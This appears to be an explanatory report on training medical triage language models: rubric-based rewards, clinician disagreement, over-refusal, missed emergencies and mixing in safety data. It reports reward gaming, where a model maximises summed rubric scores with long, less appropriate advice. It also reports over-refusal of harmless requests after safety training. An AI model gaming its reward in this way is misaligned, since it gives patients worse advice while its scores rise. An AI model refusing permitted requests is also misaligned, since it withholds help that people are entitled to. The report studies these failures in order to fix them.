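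### Scoring answers against a checklist

Instead of casting a single vote, experts can supply a rubric, a list of criteria that a good answer should meet. A rubric makes omissions visible, whereas a clinician comparing two fluent answers could easily miss what both left out. In *A rubric-based controlled comparison of frontier language models on expert-authored clinical reasoning* (2026), three leading models met 87.5–100% of the criteria for format and style, but only 28.5–44.8% of those for reasoning and safety. The paper suggests making a preference pair wherever one model meets a heavily weighted criterion and another fails it.

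In *ClinAlign*, Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models on rubrics that physicians had checked. For each of 7,034 medical questions, three physicians voted for one of two answers. GPT-5.1 then drafted a rubric that fitted the majority's choice. One physician suggested corrections and another checked them, for up to three rounds. The work took 632 hours and cost about $15,000, or roughly five minutes and two dollars per question.

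They then used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model, and had another language model score its answers against the rubrics. HealthBench is OpenAI's collection of health conversations with scoring criteria. The other two scores come from a separate medical test.

| Training | HealthBench | Reasoning | Safety and ethics |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.6 | 39.2 | 66.1 |
| Rubrics drafted by GPT-5.1 | 46.9 | 39.2 | 85.3 |
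| Rubrics edited by physicians | 51.0 | 46.1 | 81.7 |
| Rubrics based on 119 general principles | 51.1 | 42.2 | 80.7 |
| The same, with 16,872 more questions | 52.9 | 44.7 | 87.2 |

All the rubrics improved safety considerably. The physicians' edits helped with reasoning and overall answer quality, but the safety score was 3.6 points lower than with the unedited drafts. Lyu and colleagues write that the edits made triage and escalation more consistent, but the safety score does not confirm this. They did not train a model on the physicians' votes alone, so they did not measure the advantage of rubrics over votes.

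### When a higher score means worse advice

The usual way to turn a rubric into a reward is to add up the weights of the criteria an answer meets. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found that this can make medical advice worse. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on medical rubrics and used a judge model to score its answers for coverage and appropriateness. Coverage is the score on the detailed criteria that HealthBench attaches to each question. Appropriateness is the score on separate criteria written by physicians, such as whether an emergency referral is clear rather than buried in text.

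| Reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Sum of criteria | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Sum of criteria, with shorter answers | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Same criteria, in groups that must hold together | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Rewritten groups with failure clauses | 35.0 | 36.8 |

With the sum, the model met more criteria, but its replies were less than half as appropriate. It answered the message "My baby has a fever" with 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria. Limiting the length of the replies hardly helped.

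The trouble is that easy criteria can make up for a missed critical one. The researchers edited the untrained model's answers to see how the reward would change. Naming one more relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9. Their remedy sorts the criteria into groups and gives credit for a group only if the answer meets all of it:

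$$R_{\text{sum}} = \frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_i w_i}, \qquad R_{\text{group}} = \frac{\sum_k W_k \prod_{i \in k} s_i}{\sum_k W_k}$$

Here *s<sub>i</sub>* is 1 if the answer meets criterion *i* and 0 if it does not, *w<sub>i</sub>* is the criterion's weight, and *W<sub>k</sub>* is the total weight of group *k*.

An invented rubric for the chest-pain message shows the difference. Its urgency items are "call emergency services now" (weight 3), "do not drive" (1) and "this could be a heart attack" (1). Its explanation items are other causes, risk factors, warning signs and useful tests, each with a weight of 1. Answer A meets all the urgency items and no others. Answer B meets all the explanation items and also mentions the heart.

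| Reward | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of criteria | 5/9 | 5/9 |
| Groups | 5/9 | 4/9 |
| Groups that fail if the advice delays emergency care | 5/9 | 0 |

The sum cannot tell them apart. Grouping puts answer A slightly ahead, and the failure clause removes all credit from answer B.

Grouping the criteria only partly solved the problem, since even the best version tested scored well below the untrained model on appropriateness. Credit still adds up across groups, so the model was still rewarded for longer answers. Putting all the criteria into one group produced answers that were no more appropriate. It also gave the model less to learn from, because in about two thirds of the sets of sampled answers, every answer received the same reward.

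SFT on ready-made answers from the same collection scored much higher on appropriateness, at 66.3, but lowered accuracy on medical exam questions from 65.2% to 59.5%. For a hospital, good demonstrations may therefore be a safer use of a rubric than reinforcement learning. The result also casts some doubt on the HealthBench gains in *ClinAlign*, because a model can score higher on HealthBench while giving worse advice.

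### Training directly on safety labels

*Neurosymbolic Alignment for Physiologically-Safe Clinical Language Models* (2026) based preferences directly on physiological safety. The resulting seven-billion-parameter model scored 86.4% on a rule-based safety check, compared with 65.2% for the preference method ORPO. Training on safety scenarios without those preferences also helped less.

A safety score can still mislead if it gives too little weight to harmless requests. Nghiem, Panda and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Safety and Helpfulness in Healthcare AI Assistants through Iterative Preference Alignment*, trained medical AI assistants not to comply with harmful requests, such as how to falsify patient records. After one round of training, the safety score of Meditron-8B, a medical model, rose from 0.57 to 0.81, but the share of harmless requests it refused or hedged on rose from 17% to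 79%. About a quarter of the prompts were harmless, so a model that refused every request would score about 0.75. A hospital should therefore give clinicians harmless messages to rate as well as dangerous ones, and count unnecessary alarms separately.

### When clinicians disagree

Yang and colleagues had clinicians settle disagreements between models, but clinicians also disagree with one another. In *ClinAlign*, all three physicians preferred the same answer in only 55.2% of pairs, and their Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.47. The physicians agreed even less often with the ordinary users who first labelled the pairs, so a hospital should not assume that public preference data reflect clinical judgement.

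*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) examined why physicians disagreed about whether answers met particular criteria. They disagreed in 22.5% of cases. The rate was 28.0% when the conversation lacked information or was ambiguous, compared with 13.2% when there was no uncertainty. Genuine medical uncertainty made almost no difference (13.4%). Removing the votes of seven unusually strict or lenient physicians hardly changed the result.

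This is a reason to try to repair some disputed cases before discarding them. If a message mentions chest pain but not the patient's age or how long the pain has lasted, clinicians may be imagining different patients. The hospital can add the missing facts to the message or make the chosen answer a request for them, provided that asking doesn't delay urgent care. But missing information explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, so many disputes will remain.

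Developers have several ways to handle those:

| Treatment | How it works | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Drop | Train only on pairs with high agreement | Loses dangers that only some experts notice |
| Weight | Train less strongly on disputed pairs | Weakens the lesson from rare, difficult cases |
| Keep | Use the share of votes as the label | Treats a safety objection as a matter of taste |

*RA-DPO* (2026), a method for detecting sexism, selects preference pairs partly by how well annotators agreed. *SP^2DPO* (2026) proposes multiplying a pair's influence by a factor such as *e*<sup>−λ*u*</sup>, where *u* measures disagreement and λ controls how quickly the influence falls as disagreement rises, but does not fully test this. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) keeps most disputed pairs, discarding only those with an exact 50–50 split. It counts a tie as half a vote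 for each answer and uses the resulting share of the votes as the label.

A share can replace the fixed label in the DPO loss too. If *p* is the share of votes for the first answer and *m* is its DPO margin over the second, the loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L} = -p\,\log \sigma(m) - (1-p)\,\log \sigma(-m)$$

In ordinary DPO, where *p* = 1, the loss always falls as the margin widens. If the first answer gets two votes out of three, so that *p* = 2/3, the loss is lowest at a margin of log 2 (about 0.69) and rises beyond it. This suits disagreements over whether the warmer or the briefer answer is better.

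This method does not suit disputes over whether an answer is dangerous. In the example above, a share of two thirds would still train the assistant to favour answer B, and the vote of the clinician who saw the risk would only make the error smaller. *No Preference Left Behind* (2024) found that ordinary DPO widened the margins for majority preferences, while the margins for minority preferences became more negative. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) notes that methods which treat disagreement as noise assume a single right label. That assumption is reasonable for the urgency of chest pain, but the majority may not have chosen the right label.

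The hospital should therefore settle disputes about safety by discussion and use vote shares only for disputes about style. If one clinician rates an answer as dangerous, the others should see the reason and rate the answer again. If they still disagree, the hospital should leave the pair out of preference training and refer the case to a senior clinician. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) makes a similar distinction, removing labels that contradict the preference and keeping valid differences of judgement.

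Disputed cases also belong in the test set. *PLC-DPO* (2026) sorts 10,461 human-labelled pairs into unanimous, split and mostly tied groups for evaluation. With the same grouping, the hospital could see whether its assistant fails on clear emergencies or only on cases where its own clinicians disagree.

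## How does a specialist model learn when to refuse, warn or refer a case to a human?

A triage assistant can miss a danger by treating a dangerous case as routine, or it can over-refuse by refusing or raising an alarm over something harmless. Training against one error often increases the other. In one experiment, models trained only on dangerous prompts refused 74–94% of harmless prompts that resembled them. Adding harmless lookalikes to the training data reversed some of this over-refusal.

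Recent tests of medical chatbots found both kinds of error, but researchers have only speculated about the role of training data.

### When most alarms are false

Suppose the assistant handles 10,000 messages, of which 1% describe emergencies. It raises an alarm for 95% of the emergencies (its sensitivity) and raises none for 90% of the other messages (its specificity).

| | Emergency | No emergency |
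|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 95 | 990 |
| No alarm | 5 | 8,910 |

Only 95 of the 1,085 alarms, about 9%, are real. A specificity of 99% would cut the false alarms to 99, so nearly half of all alarms would be real. Overall accuracy is a poor guide here because an assistant that never raised an alarm would be right 99% of the time, compared with 90% for this one, despite missing every emergency.

### Matched examples

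To reduce both errors, the training data need cases from both sides of the boundary that are otherwise as similar as possible. For the hospital, they might look like this:

| Message | Right response |
|---|---|
| "I've had a headache since lunch. I skipped my usual coffee." | Advise on self-care and warning signs |
| "I've had a headache since lunch. It came on within seconds and it's the worst of my life." | Send to emergency care |
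| "My father struggles to swallow his heart tablets. Can he have them as a liquid?" | Answer |
| "My father refuses his heart tablets. How can I hide them in his food?" | Help in part and refer to his doctor |
| "How can I hide tablets in my father's food so that he's too ill to change his will?" | Refuse and alert staff |

Both headache messages begin with the same symptom, so a model that relies on the opening will get one of them wrong. *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (2026) tested models at five points in conversations between a nurse and a patient, and found that information beyond the patient's main complaint did not improve the models' triage.

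In *OpenSafeIntent*, Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues (2026) built a test from sets like the one about the father's tablets. For each of 115 tasks, a language model wrote a harmless, an ambiguous and a malicious version, plus four rewordings of the ambiguous one. A second model and four human annotators checked the results.

Models with the same average safety can differ in how often they answer every prompt in a matched set safely. Suppose two models each answer ten sets of three prompts and give six unsafe answers, so both are safe 80% of the time. If one model's errors all fall in two sets, it handles the other eight sets safely, while a model with one error in each of six sets handles only four safely. Uppaal and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 and Llama 3.1 8B had similar average safety, but GPT-5.4 was safe across whole sets more often.

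### Training on one side only

In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026) measured the effect of leaving harmless requests out of safety training. They used 5,000 jailbreaks, which are prompts that disguise a harmful request, for example as role play. Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered each one 64 times, and three judge models voted on whether each answer was harmful. The researchers kept the 2,388 prompts that had produced both harmful and safe answers, then trained the model on the half that most often produced harmful ones, using its own safe answers as demonstrations.

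Another version alternated the same examples with an equal number of harmless prompts written in the style of jailbreaks, each with a helpful answer.

| Training of the 8B model | Harmful answers to jailbreaks | Refusals of harmless lookalikes | Refusals of plain harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5% | 22.4% | 4.5% |
| Plain harmless prompts | 12.8% | 32.4% | 4.7% |
| Hardest jailbreaks | 2.1% | 83.8% | 32.0% |
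| Hardest jailbreaks and lookalikes | 5.1% | 49.0% | 14.3% |
| Random jailbreaks and lookalikes | 7.9% | 30.0% | 16.7% |

Training on jailbreaks alone taught the model to refuse almost anything that looked like one. Adding harmless lookalikes to the training data removed more than half of the increase in refusals of lookalikes, but the model still refused twice as many of them as before training. It also became slightly less safe. Training on randomly chosen jailbreaks instead of hard ones led to fewer refusals but more harmful answers. The effects were larger in a model with three billion parameters, which refused 14.3% of lookalikes before training, 90.0% after training on jailbreaks alone, and 66.2% when the training data included matched lookalikes.

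If the hospital adds emergencies with chest pain and no harmless messages about chests, it should expect a similar result.

### Harmless requests that look harmful

Bianchi and colleagues (2023) showed that a small share of safety demonstrations could make a model much safer, but too many made it refuse harmless requests, a problem called over-refusal. XSTest and OR-Bench, described in *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), measure over-refusal with harmless prompts that contain risky language. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example "How to kill a python process", a question about stopping a computer program.

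Newer datasets provide such prompts for training. FakeHarm, from *Safety for Whom?* (2026), covers 18 types, including figures of speech, fiction, historical discussion and dangerous verbs applied to harmless objects. A language model writes five short prompts for each combination of type and topic. Three filters then remove near-duplicates, prompts that a safety classifier labels harmful, and prompts for which the model being trained has not produced a verified helpful answer.

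The last filter drops any harmless prompt that the model refuses every time, because there is no helpful answer to keep. These are the prompts where the model most needs correction. Gupta and colleagues had the same problem on a small scale, losing about 9% of their lookalikes after four attempts at each. A hospital should have clinicians answer these prompts instead of dropping them.

The wording of refusals also affects what a model learns. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) split each refusal in safety data into a stock sentence, such as "I can't help with that", and the reason for refusing. They found that the stock sentences encouraged models to rely on superficial cues, and that training on the reasons alone reduced false refusals while keeping safety at a comparable level. The hospital's demonstration for the message about the father's will should therefore explain that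 secretly giving someone medicine could seriously harm them.

### Sorting errors by how often they occur

*DT-Guard* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) shows how a developer can choose between SFT and DPO separately for each example. It describes a four-billion-parameter classifier that checks users' prompts and models' answers for danger. The classifier outputs three labels in order: the intent (normal, risky or an attack), the category of risk, and whether the text is safe, unsafe or borderline. Its 811,897 training examples were 55% safe, 39% unsafe and 6% borderline.

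The initial supervised fine-tuning data included written reasoning for all borderline examples and for half of the rest. The finished classifier outputs only the labels, which keeps it fast. Including reasoning in every example lowered the average F1 score from 0.856 to 0.828, probably because the model then had to classify without the reasoning it had learned to write.

After this stage, the model labelled each training example three times:

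| Correct attempts | Diagnosis | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Mastered | No further training |
| 1 or 2 | Unstable | DPO, with a correct attempt as chosen and a wrong one as rejected |
| 0 | Persistent failure | SFT on the right labels, with reasoning |

DPO needs a correct answer to prefer over a wrong one. If the model fails on every attempt, SFT has to supply that answer. If the model is sometimes right, DPO can make it right more consistently. Suppose the hospital's filter for urgent messages is tested three times on the question from the person whose father died of a heart attack. If it wrongly raises an alarm all three times, the example goes to SFT. If it raises an alarm only once, the hospital can pair that response with a correct one and use them for DPO.

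| | Prompts (10 tests) | Answers (7 tests) | Average | XSTest prompts | SORRY-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial SFT | 0.859 | 0.860 | 0.860 | 0.936 | 0.702 |
| SFT on persistent failures | 0.865 | 0.863 | 0.864 | 0.867 | 0.818 |
| DPO on unstable cases | 0.886 | 0.870 | 0.878 | 0.929 | 0.846 |

DPO brought the larger gain, and the resulting model beat Qwen3Guard-8B, a classifier twice its size, which averaged 0.858. In the last two columns, the score on SORRY-Bench, the refusal test, rose from 0.702 to 0.818, probably because the model missed fewer dangers. But the score on XSTest, which has many harmless examples that look dangerous, fell sharply at the same stage, which suggests more false alarms. DPO then recovered most of that loss.

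These are guesses about the errors, because the study reports only F1:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{hits}}{2 \times \text{hits} + \text{false alarms} + \text{misses}}$$

On a test with 100 dangerous messages, a classifier that misses 5 and raises 20 false alarms has an F1 score of 0.88, the same as one that misses 20 and raises a single false alarm. A hospital would want to know the number of misses and false alarms as well as the score.

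The study also never swapped the treatments, for example by using SFT on the unstable cases, so it does not show that the sorting caused the gains. Three attempts give only a rough measure of persistent failure. A model that gets an example right 30% of the time will still fail all three attempts about 34% of the time. Some persistent failures may also be labeling errors, so a clinician should check them before the hospital trains on them.

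### Questions outside the model's field

Sometimes the right response is to abstain, because the question lies outside what the assistant knows. Shankar, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *Energy Landscapes Enable Reliable Abstention in Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models for Healthcare*, trained a filter for a system that answers questions from guidelines on women's health. The questions it should let through came from those guidelines. The questions it should stop were of two main kinds:

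- **Misleading clinical questions.** A language model kept the structure of a real question but moved it to another specialty, for example by replacing "uterus" with "prostate".
- **Unrelated questions.** These came from a general medical exam collection and a reading test.

The filter gives each question a number called its energy. Low energy lets the system answer, and high energy makes it abstain. One part of the training loss is

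$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{energy}} = T \log\Bigl(1 + e^{(E_{\text{in}} - E_{\text{out}} + m)/T}\Bigr)$$

where *E*<sub>in</sub> is the energy of a question inside the field, *E*<sub>out</sub> that of a question outside it, *m* the desired gap and *T* a constant that smooths the curve. The loss approaches zero once the outside question's energy is higher by clearly more than *m*.

The AUROC of such a filter is the chance that it gives a random question from outside the field a higher energy than a random one from inside, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On a mixture of misleading questions (hard negatives) and unrelated ones (easy negatives), the filter scored 0.970 after training on all kinds, 0.787 after training on only easy negatives, and 0.803 after training without them. Hard negatives therefore could not replace easy ones. A filter trained only on hard negatives did especially badly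 on easy ones, where a threshold that classified 95% of one class correctly misclassified 97–98% of the other.

The filter works on vectors that represent the questions, and Shankar and colleagues have not built it into a complete answering system or tested it with clinicians. A triage assistant also has to refer the people it can't advise to someone who can. If the hospital trained its assistant on adults and a parent writes about a feverish baby, replying only "I can't advise on children" could delay urgent care. Each demonstration of abstaining should therefore include a handover to a nurse.

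The order of training may also matter. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) taught models both to admit ignorance and to refuse harmful requests. Teaching them to refuse harmful requests first substantially reduced their general ability and correct answers to knowledge questions, while the reverse order preserved both.

### Losing refusals through harmless training

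A hospital that fine-tunes a safe general model can weaken the model's refusals without using any harmful data. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) report that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at first refused to explain how to rob a bank, but began to plan the robbery after SFT on 1,600 examples from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions. A copy given the same amount of training on school mathematics still refused.

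They repeated this with seven chat models and five harmless datasets, running each combination three times. They counted a run as weakened if the share of harmful requests the model complied with rose by at least 10 percentage points.

| Training data | Runs with weakened refusals |
|---|---|
| Alpaca (general instructions) | 21 of 21 |
| Dolly (general instructions) | 18 of 21 |
| Code-Alpaca (programming instructions) | 15 of 21 |
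| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 3 of 21 |
| MedQA (medical exam questions) | 0 of 21 |

The medical result offers limited reassurance because the hospital's demonstrations are written advice, which is closer to Alpaca than to MedQA's multiple-choice answers.

Cao and colleagues tested whether training had erased the models' distinction between harmful and harmless requests. They used a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity. They trained it to separate the two kinds of request in each original model, then applied it unchanged after the model's training. The probe worked as well as before at the end of the request, even in a model that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests. At the last position before the answer, the gap between harmful and harmless requests shrank to a median of 38% of its original size where refusals had weakened, compared with 87% where they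 had not. The information was still present, though a probe cannot show whether a model uses it. The result suggests that the hospital may need to restore the refusals rather than teach the assistant again which requests are dangerous.

*RefusalGuard* (2026), however, reports a substantial drop in safety after training on the mathematics dataset GSM8K, including in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model that kept its refusals in the runs by Cao and colleagues. Training details probably matter. In *DataRx*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that a higher learning rate made models less safe on most tasks, although it usually improved their task scores. A developer who tunes only for the task score could therefore choose the less safe setting.

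### How many safety examples to add

The usual protection is to mix safety examples into the specialist data. Zhang and colleagues added one safety example for every hundred task examples. With 9,216 MedQA questions, that is only about 92. They took them from two public collections, BeaverTails and Aegis, and measured the share of harmful requests that got an unsafe answer:

| Safety examples added to MedQA | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B |
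|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.9% | 17.5% | 74.6% |
| BeaverTails, at random | 78.4% | 69.5% | 91.7% |
| BeaverTails, selected | 11.6% | 15.3% | 61.6% |
| Aegis, at random | 3.3% | 27.1% | 31.9% |
| Aegis, selected | 0.8% | 2.3% | 24.6% |

Random examples from BeaverTails, a collection meant to improve safety, made all three models much more dangerous. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to noisy examples in the collection. Accuracy on the medical exam changed by only about one point, so it would not have revealed the problem.

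Their selection method, DataRx, looks for refusals that the model lacks. It first averages the model's internal activity over 100 refusals and over 100 harmful answers. An answer's refusal score *R* is its similarity to the first average minus its similarity to the second. Each candidate then gets the score

$$\text{SAS} = R(x, y_{\text{safe}}) - R(x, y_{\text{own}})$$

where *y*<sub>safe</sub> is the refusal supplied by the collection and *y*<sub>own</sub> is the model's own answer to the same request. If the two score 0.30 and −0.20, the example is worth 0.50. If the model already refuses and scores 0.28, the example is worth just 0.02.

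DataRx also considers only harmful requests paired with refusals, which may account for part of its advantage over random choice. But using only refusals is not enough by itself. *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) picked refusals evenly from different categories of harm. Adding 150 of them lowered the model's harmfulness score from 2.37 without safety data to 1.19, while random examples lowered it to 1.48. But when Zhang and colleagues applied the same method to BeaverTails, Llama gave unsafe answers to 27.9% of harmful requests on average across seven tasks, more than the 20.2% without any safety data.

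No single percentage is therefore safe to copy. *FalseReject* (2025) used about 10%, mixing 1,300 of its harmless requests that look harmful with 12,000 general examples. It started from base models with no safety training, and such models may need more. In the DataRx experiments, larger shares of safety data generally increased over-refusal, and adding more Aegis data sometimes made models less safe again. The hospital could start with about a hundred carefully checked refusals and the same number of harmless lookalikes, then measure how often the model refuses harmless requests and how often it answers ones it should refuse before adding more. If it uses preference pairs, it also has to avoid pairing two similar refusals, because training on such pairs made Razin and colleagues' models refuse less.

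### Partial help

A refusal is often the wrong answer to an ambiguous request. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-5 to judge whether its answer is safe instead of judging the user's intent. An earlier model, o3, gave a fully detailed answer to a question about igniting a pyrotechnic mixture, but refused a request for the same information in slightly more suspicious wording.

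The method builds on deliberative alignment, in which a model learns to reason from written rules. During SFT, the model learns to choose between a direct answer, a safe completion that stays general, and a refusal that offers alternatives. During reinforcement learning, the reward is

$$r = h \times s$$

where *h* is helpfulness and *s* is safety, both from 0 to 1. Helpfulness includes offering a useful alternative. Suppose the hospital's rules forbid advice on giving medicine secretly. These invented scores are for the question about hiding a father's tablets in his food:

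| Answer | *h* | *s* | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explains how to hide the tablets | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| "I can't help with that." | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| Suggests asking why he refuses, mentions liquid medicines and refers to his doctor | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.70 |
| Describes in general terms which foods hide a taste | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.72 |

Because the reward is a product, helpfulness cannot make up for a severe violation, but it can still make up for a mild one, as the last row shows. The hospital would therefore have to score anything that endangers a patient as 0.

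Yuan and colleagues at OpenAI compared two models that differed only in their safety training, using about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT. The model trained with safe completions answered ambiguous requests more safely than the other model and was about as safe on malicious ones. They also report that its mistakes were less severe and its answers more helpful.

However, Uppaal and colleagues sorted models' answers to ambiguous requests by type and found that general discussion of the original request was often unsafe, because it could still reveal weak points or useful strategies. Answers that turned the request into a safer task and gave concrete help with that task were much less likely to be unsafe. The third answer in the table does this, so it would make the better demonstration.

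### Tests of missed emergencies

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a consumer service for health questions, in January 2026. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 60 case descriptions written by clinicians, each in 16 versions. In 33 of 64 answers to clear emergencies, the service recommended care within 24–48 hours instead of the emergency department. It also recommended too much care in 83 of 128 answers to cases that patients could manage at home.

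The 64 emergency answers covered only two conditions, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 misses. In the asthma cases, the service noted an early sign of failing breathing, then played it down because the patient could still speak in full sentences. A hospital could use such answers as hard negatives. In a separate test of four textbook emergencies, including stroke, the service missed none of 128.

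Irrelevant details also changed the model's behaviour. When a patient said they had thought about taking pills, all 16 answers showed a crisis banner if the message contained only symptoms, but none did if it also included normal blood results. Training examples could target this by pairing two messages that need the same response, one with the blood results and one without.

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, gave the same emergency descriptions to six other models. They counted 17% as missed with the original multiple-choice prompt. With patients' wording, they counted 50% as missed when the models answered in free text and 21% when the models had to reply with one letter. In every free-text "miss", the model advised seeking care the same day, and it often said when to go to the emergency department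 instead. The researchers did not test ChatGPT Health, but their results suggest that the 52% miss rate is a poor estimate for chatbots in general.

*Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) tested chatbots on 28 sets of psychiatric cases, with four levels of urgency in each set. The chatbots missed 23 of 415 emergencies (5.5%), and 763 of their 786 errors overstated the urgency. They correctly rated only 19.6% of the cases that needed care within a week. Chatbots that missed fewer emergencies tended to overstate urgency more (rank correlation −0.73).

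The chatbots ranked the cases similarly and differed mainly in where they set the thresholds between levels. Rules for relabelling each chatbot's output improved accuracy on reworded versions of the same cases, without increasing the number of missed emergencies. A hospital with this problem should try adjusting the thresholds before it writes new training data.

Neither study tested by experiment whether training data caused the errors. Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest that the data may contain too few cases at the extremes of urgency. Weilnhammer and colleagues suggest that it may contain too many stories of mental decline, or that safety training made the chatbots overcautious. To test such explanations, researchers would have to train copies of a model on different data and compare their errors.

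### Reporting the two errors separately

The mix of test cases can make a single accuracy score almost meaningless. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology*, six models reached 89.11% accuracy, but half the cases were emergencies. A model that always sent patients to hospital would have scored 50% on this test and 1% on the hospital's real messages.

A model's rate of carrying out harmful instructions also doesn't reliably predict its rate of refusing harmless ones. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) tested 72 models and found almost no correlation between the two rates (−0.10). This is consistent with the trade-off among the psychiatric chatbots, because a better model can make fewer errors of both kinds, while moving any one model's threshold reduces one kind and increases the other.

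Severity matters too. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* reports it for 150 answers per model to questions about breathing problems:

| | ChatGPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Grok 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the reference (weighted kappa) | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| Not urgent enough | 7 | 14 | 20 |
| Severely so | 2 | 5 | 8 |
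| Not urgent enough, among 50 high-risk answers | 4 | 8 | 11 |
| Too urgent | 8 | 10 | 11 |

Despite an agreement of 0.92, the model gave insufficiently urgent advice in 8% of high-risk answers. The definition of a miss also has to be explicit. The systematic review *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care* found miss rates from 2% to 17.2%, and the lowest came from a study that may have used a stricter definition.

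False alarms and refusals should be measured in similar detail. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) counts partial refusals separately from full ones. *Useless but Safe?* (2026) checks whether a model becomes helpful once the user explains a harmless purpose. The hospital could test this by having the person who asked about heart attack symptoms add, "I feel fine. I'm asking because of my father."

For the 10,000 messages, an invented breakdown before and after a new round of training might be:

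| Error | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency, told to stay at home | 1 | 3 |
| Emergency, told to see a doctor tomorrow | 4 | 2 |
| No emergency, sent an ambulance | 40 | 10 |
| No emergency, called by a nurse | 950 | 950 |

The total number of misses is still five, and there are 30 fewer false alarms, so sensitivity is unchanged and specificity is slightly higher. But two more patients with emergencies now stay at home, and the hospital should not release the new version until it knows why.
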